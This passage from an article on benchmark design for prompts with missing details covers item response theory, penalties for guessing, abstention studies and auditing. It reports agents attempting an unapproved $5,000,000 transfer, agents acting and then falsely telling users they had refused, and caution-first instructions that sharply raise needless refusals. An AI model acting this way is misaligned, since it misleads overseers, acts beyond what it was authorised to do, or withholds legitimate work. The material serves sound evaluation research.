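A prompt's average success also depends on which models attempt it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each prompt together. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, the chance that model *i* succeeds on prompt *j* is

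*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the prompt's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is two units stronger succeeds 88% of the time. Designers can therefore compare prompts that different models attempted.

The formula assumes that strong models nearly always pass an easy prompt and weak models nearly always fail a hard one. This assumption fails when a missing detail leaves a prompt with four equally likely readings, because strong and weak models both guess the right one 25% of the time.

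The method can also rate a problem as hard because the problem is faulty. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 5,000 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and looked for features that made problems hard. A flawed reference answer had the largest effect. Problems with this flaw were 3.7 units harder than the others, which cuts the odds of success about 40-fold. Needing several linked calculations added only 1.5 units. The flaw affected about 1% of the problems tested, so the estimate is based on 13 problems at most.

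### Telling a hard gap from a hard task

A failure rate reflects both the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of the gap. To separate them, a designer can measure success on the full prompt, on the altered prompt when the model can't ask questions, and on the altered prompt when it can ask and get answers. The table applies this to four invented prompts.

| Prompt and missing detail | Full version | Altered, no questions | Altered, questions answered |
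|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop plan, year missing | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Workshop plan, lunch arrangements missing | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Hotel booking form, client code missing | 95% | 3% | 90% |
| Timetable for 400 conference speakers, length of breaks missing | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Without asking questions, models fail the booking form 97% of the time and the timetable 95% of the time. Sorting by failure rate would put both in the hard tier, but only the booking form has a hard gap. The timetable task is itself hard, since models fail it 80% of the time even when they are given every detail.

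Dividing the success rate without questions by the success rate on the full version gives a rough estimate of how often a model fills the gap by itself, whether by guessing or by looking the answer up. The estimate is 95% for the year, 42% for lunch, 3% for the client code and 25% for the breaks. The calculation assumes that filling the gap doesn't affect the rest of the work.

The timetable estimate is also unreliable. With 20 attempts at each version, 20% and 5% would mean four successes versus one, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is better to keep only tasks whose full version the model solves at least 90% of the time, a standard close to the one HiL-Bench set for its best reference model.

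The success rate when models can ask questions shows whether they notice the gap and ask about it. For the booking form, that rate is 90%, so the client code is easy to ask about, though hard to guess. If the three rates were 95%, 3% and 10%, models would also be failing to ask, and the gap would belong in a higher tier.

One workable scheme is to rate a gap easy if models resolve it unaided at least 80% of the time, hard if they resolve it less than 20% of the time, and medium in between, and then to split the hard tier by how often models succeed when they can ask questions. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the designer should publish the three rates alongside them.

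### Scoring the missing client code when nobody can answer

If the model can't ask questions, a test that requires the right client code mostly measures luck. A fair grader would check the rest of the booking form as usual and require the model to leave the code blank, say that it is missing and not submit the form. The tier should depend on how often models do this, since almost none will match the hidden code.

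*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that move money on public blockchains, where nobody can reverse a transfer. When a transfer should not go ahead, a refusal or a clarifying question counts as a pass. The paper points out that task-completion benchmarks instead give credit for choosing a plausible reading and none for refusing.

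A model that invents a code should fail even if the code happens to be right. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied this rule to three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. Of their 1,000 questions, 18 had no answer in the documents, and any answer to one of those counted as a violation. They asked each question three times. Google's system answered in 53 of the 54 trials on the unanswerable questions, and 33 of its answers were factually correct, so grading on accuracy alone would have credited those unsupported answers. OpenAI's system answered in 22% of the trials and the system from CustomGPT.ai, the authors' own company, in 17%. The difference between those two is too small to matter with so few trials.

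That strictness would be wrong for the missing lunch arrangements. A plan with a clearly stated buffet lunch is useful, even if the manager turns out not to want one.

### When guessing pays

A test that gives one point for success and nothing for anything else makes guessing worthwhile whenever a guess might be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that such scoring rewards unwarranted guesses. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) finds the same incentive in tests of agents. The database tasks in AgentBench compare the final state of a table with a reference, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that takes extra steps to check may run out of steps and score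 nothing.

Suppose a request has three gaps, each with two equally likely readings. A model that guesses silently and independently resolves all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Over three attempts,

pass@3 = 1 − 0.875³ = 33% and pass^3 = 0.125³ = 0.2%.

Pass@3 rewards luck, as it did with the guessed headcount earlier. Pass^3 removes nearly all of that luck, but only if the model makes new guesses on each attempt. A model that always makes the same three choices passes the same one in eight requests every time, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 12.5%.

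To catch a model that always makes the same guesses, the designer can write two sets of hidden answers that differ on all three gaps and run the same altered request against both. The same guesses can't pass both runs, but a model that asks can, because it gets different answers each time.

### Charging for wrong guesses

Another approach is to deduct points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an error cost *x* points and an abstention earn 0. A model that is right with probability *p* expects

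*p* − (1 − *p*) × *x*

from answering. To make answering worthwhile only when *p* is above some threshold *t*, the designer sets this to zero at *p* = *t*, which gives

*x* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

At *t* = 0.8, an error loses 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this rule and recommends stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. The article in *Nature* uses an equivalent scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*.

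With a penalty of 4, guesses at the missing details have these expected scores:

| Missing detail | Chance of guessing right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 95% | +0.7 |
| Lunch arrangements | 42% | −1.9 |
| Three gaps with two readings each | 12.5% | −3.4 |
| Client code | 3% | −3.8 |

If the model can't ask, it should guess the year and abstain on the rest. But if the same rule applied to whole tasks, the model should also skip the conference timetable, where even the full version has an expected score of −3. A designer who wants to test how models handle gaps can avoid this by penalizing only reliance on a wrong value and scoring ordinary failures as zero.

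The penalty also needs adjusting when the model can ask. If a question costs *c* points and always leads to success, asking earns 1 − *c*. Guessing earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which equals 1 − 5(1 − *p*). Asking is therefore better whenever

5 × (1 − *p*) > *c*.

This is the earlier rule (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, with *L* = 5. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.1 points, the model should ask even about the year. Guessing the year is the better choice only if the penalty is more than about 0.26 points.

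Penalties can change which system ranks first. Do Rosario and colleagues deducted four points for each error, without telling the systems about the penalty. Google's system had the highest accuracy, at 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's scored higher with the penalty, at 0.862 against 0.793. About two thirds of that lead comes from counting any answer to the 18 unsupported questions as an error, even if it is correct.

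### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer is fair to a model that can take it into account, but models often don't. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on three sets of questions, from grade-school arithmetic to expert-level problems. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, even when the best policy was to abstain on most of them.

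*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. It tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. Some prompts told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
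|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line had a very large effect on how often models abstained, while the threshold had almost no effect. An abstention rate of 93% left little room for a rise, but the rates of four other models, which were between 38% and 66% with the line, also rose by at most 3.4 points between *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9. In another experiment, Moon told the 12 models how likely their own answers were to be right, and the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained.

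Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time. Moon also cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident.

A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed the risk. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test, which lets a model abstain and then makes it give its best guess anyway. This shows whether it abstained on the questions it would have got wrong. The score is the share of wrong answers the model withheld plus the share of right answers it gave, minus 1. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and gives every right one, and about 0 if it abstains at random.

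Their own prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering pays above 70% confidence. It also asks the model for its confidence and gives it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
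| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Cut-off on the model's stated confidence | 56% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |

Telling GPT-5 mini to admit uncertainty caught the most errors but also withheld more than half of its right answers. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of questions. For GPT-5 mini, applying a cut-off afterwards did slightly better than the I-CALM prompt, but I-CALM did better on average across three models.

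These studies all used factual questions, so they tested models that lacked a fact rather than models that were unsure what the user wanted. Models might respond to penalties differently when they can ask the user a question. Forcing a guess would still work well for underspecified requests. If a model asks about the year but its best guess is nearly always right, the question was unnecessary.

### Right outcomes by luck (AgentAbstain)

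In tests of agents, luck can also hide a dangerous decision. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs in one way, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. For tasks that change something, the grader checks both the agent's tool calls and what it told the user.

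In one task, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B all tried to transfer $5,000,000, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A grader that checked only the final balance would have recorded all three outcomes as safe.

Other agents happened to pick the safer reading of an ambiguous word. Claude Opus 4.7 saved something it was told to "finalize" without sending it. GPT-4o took "reconcile" as a request for a report, though it could also have meant placing orders. Neither told the user that the word was ambiguous, so a different guess could have caused harm.

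In the opposite mismatch, agents carried out the action and then told the user they had refused. This happened in 2.6% of runs on tasks where they should have held back. In another 17.8%, they did nothing and did not explain why. Checking both the actions and the message catches most of these cases.

Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so their scores don't show how often a model would choose the safe reading if it repeated the task.

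### Needless caution, and why each prompt needs its full version

Rewarding abstention risks making models too cautious, which can happen easily. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) gave agents instructions that put caution first, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate of needless abstention rose from 9.8% to 86.3% on 51 tasks. Wording alone can have a similar effect. In seven tasks about documents under a legal hold, DeepSeek V4 Pro always abstained when the text contained an explicit warning and never when it described the same hold factually.

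Systems that block risky actions can also interfere with authorised tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested checks that stop an agent when it lacks a required detail, can't confirm something or has no authority to act. The checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but only 75% to 92% of authorised tasks remained usable.

Graders can best answer the objection by pairing each altered prompt with its full version and giving credit only when the model handles both correctly. A model that always acts fails every altered version, and one that always asks fails every full version, so both score zero. A model that acts at random with probability *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*) on average, never more than 25%.

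Scoring requests in pairs can also reverse a ranking. In *AMBIG-SWE*, Llama 3.1 70B asked for clarification on 94% of the short requests and Claude Sonnet 4 on 82%, but Llama also asked on 93% of the full requests, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4. If a model's responses to the two versions are independent, Llama would handle about 7% of pairs correctly (0.94 × 0.07) and Sonnet 4 about 80% (0.82 × 0.97).

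In AgentAbstain, the models did the right thing on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. On contradictory requests, the figures were 90% and 41%, so the contradictions were hard even though the tasks were not. The best two models handled almost the same share of pairs in different ways:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both |
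|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

A user who mostly gives complete instructions would probably prefer Gemini, while a company whose agents can delete records might choose Claude. The paired score doesn't show this difference, so designers should also publish the separate rates.

Pairing doesn't stop a model from learning to ask whenever anything is missing. To prevent that, the designer needs a third version in which the missing detail is easy to guess, such as the workshop request without a year. A model has judged all three versions correctly if it proceeds when the year is missing, asks when the client code is missing, and completes the full version without questions.

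### Auditing a benchmark for guessable answers

Designers may not realise that an answer is easy to guess. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search records of agents' runs for easily guessed answers and three other flaws. Each model, called a scanner, rated a run from 0 (no sign of the flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether the agent passes). People then reviewed a sample of the ratings.

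Researchers found guessable answers in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Some questions ask for the colour of a line or the label of an axis, which have only a few likely answers. In other cases, agents gave a p-value of "<0.05" without finishing the analysis, because so many papers report that result.

The formula given earlier for a developer looking for unmet requirements also gives the number of runs to read. To be 95% sure that flaws affect fewer than 5% of runs, a person who detects 80% of flaws has to read 74 runs without finding any, and a scanner that detects half has to check 119 with the same result. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 and 120.

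Scanners differ a lot in how well they detect guessable answers. The one based on GPT-5.4 detected 93% of the flaws that human reviewers confirmed, while the one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 44%. About four in ten of the GPT-5.4 scanner's flags were wrong, so a person still has to check them. The reviewers could also see the scanners' ratings, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

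For altered prompts, a designer could adapt the audit as follows:

1. List the values that a reasonable user might have meant for each gap, and estimate the chance of picking the hidden one.
2. Run several models with no way to ask questions, once with access to the files and once without. Successes that disappear without the files probably came from looking the answer up, provided the task itself doesn't need them.
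3. Use a scanner to find where each successful run got the missing value, and have a person check a sample.
4. Replace the hidden value with another plausible one, change the files to match, and run the models again.

The last step is the most revealing because a model that looks up the value or asks for it will find the new one, while a model that relies on a common default or remembers the original answer will keep giving the old one and fail.
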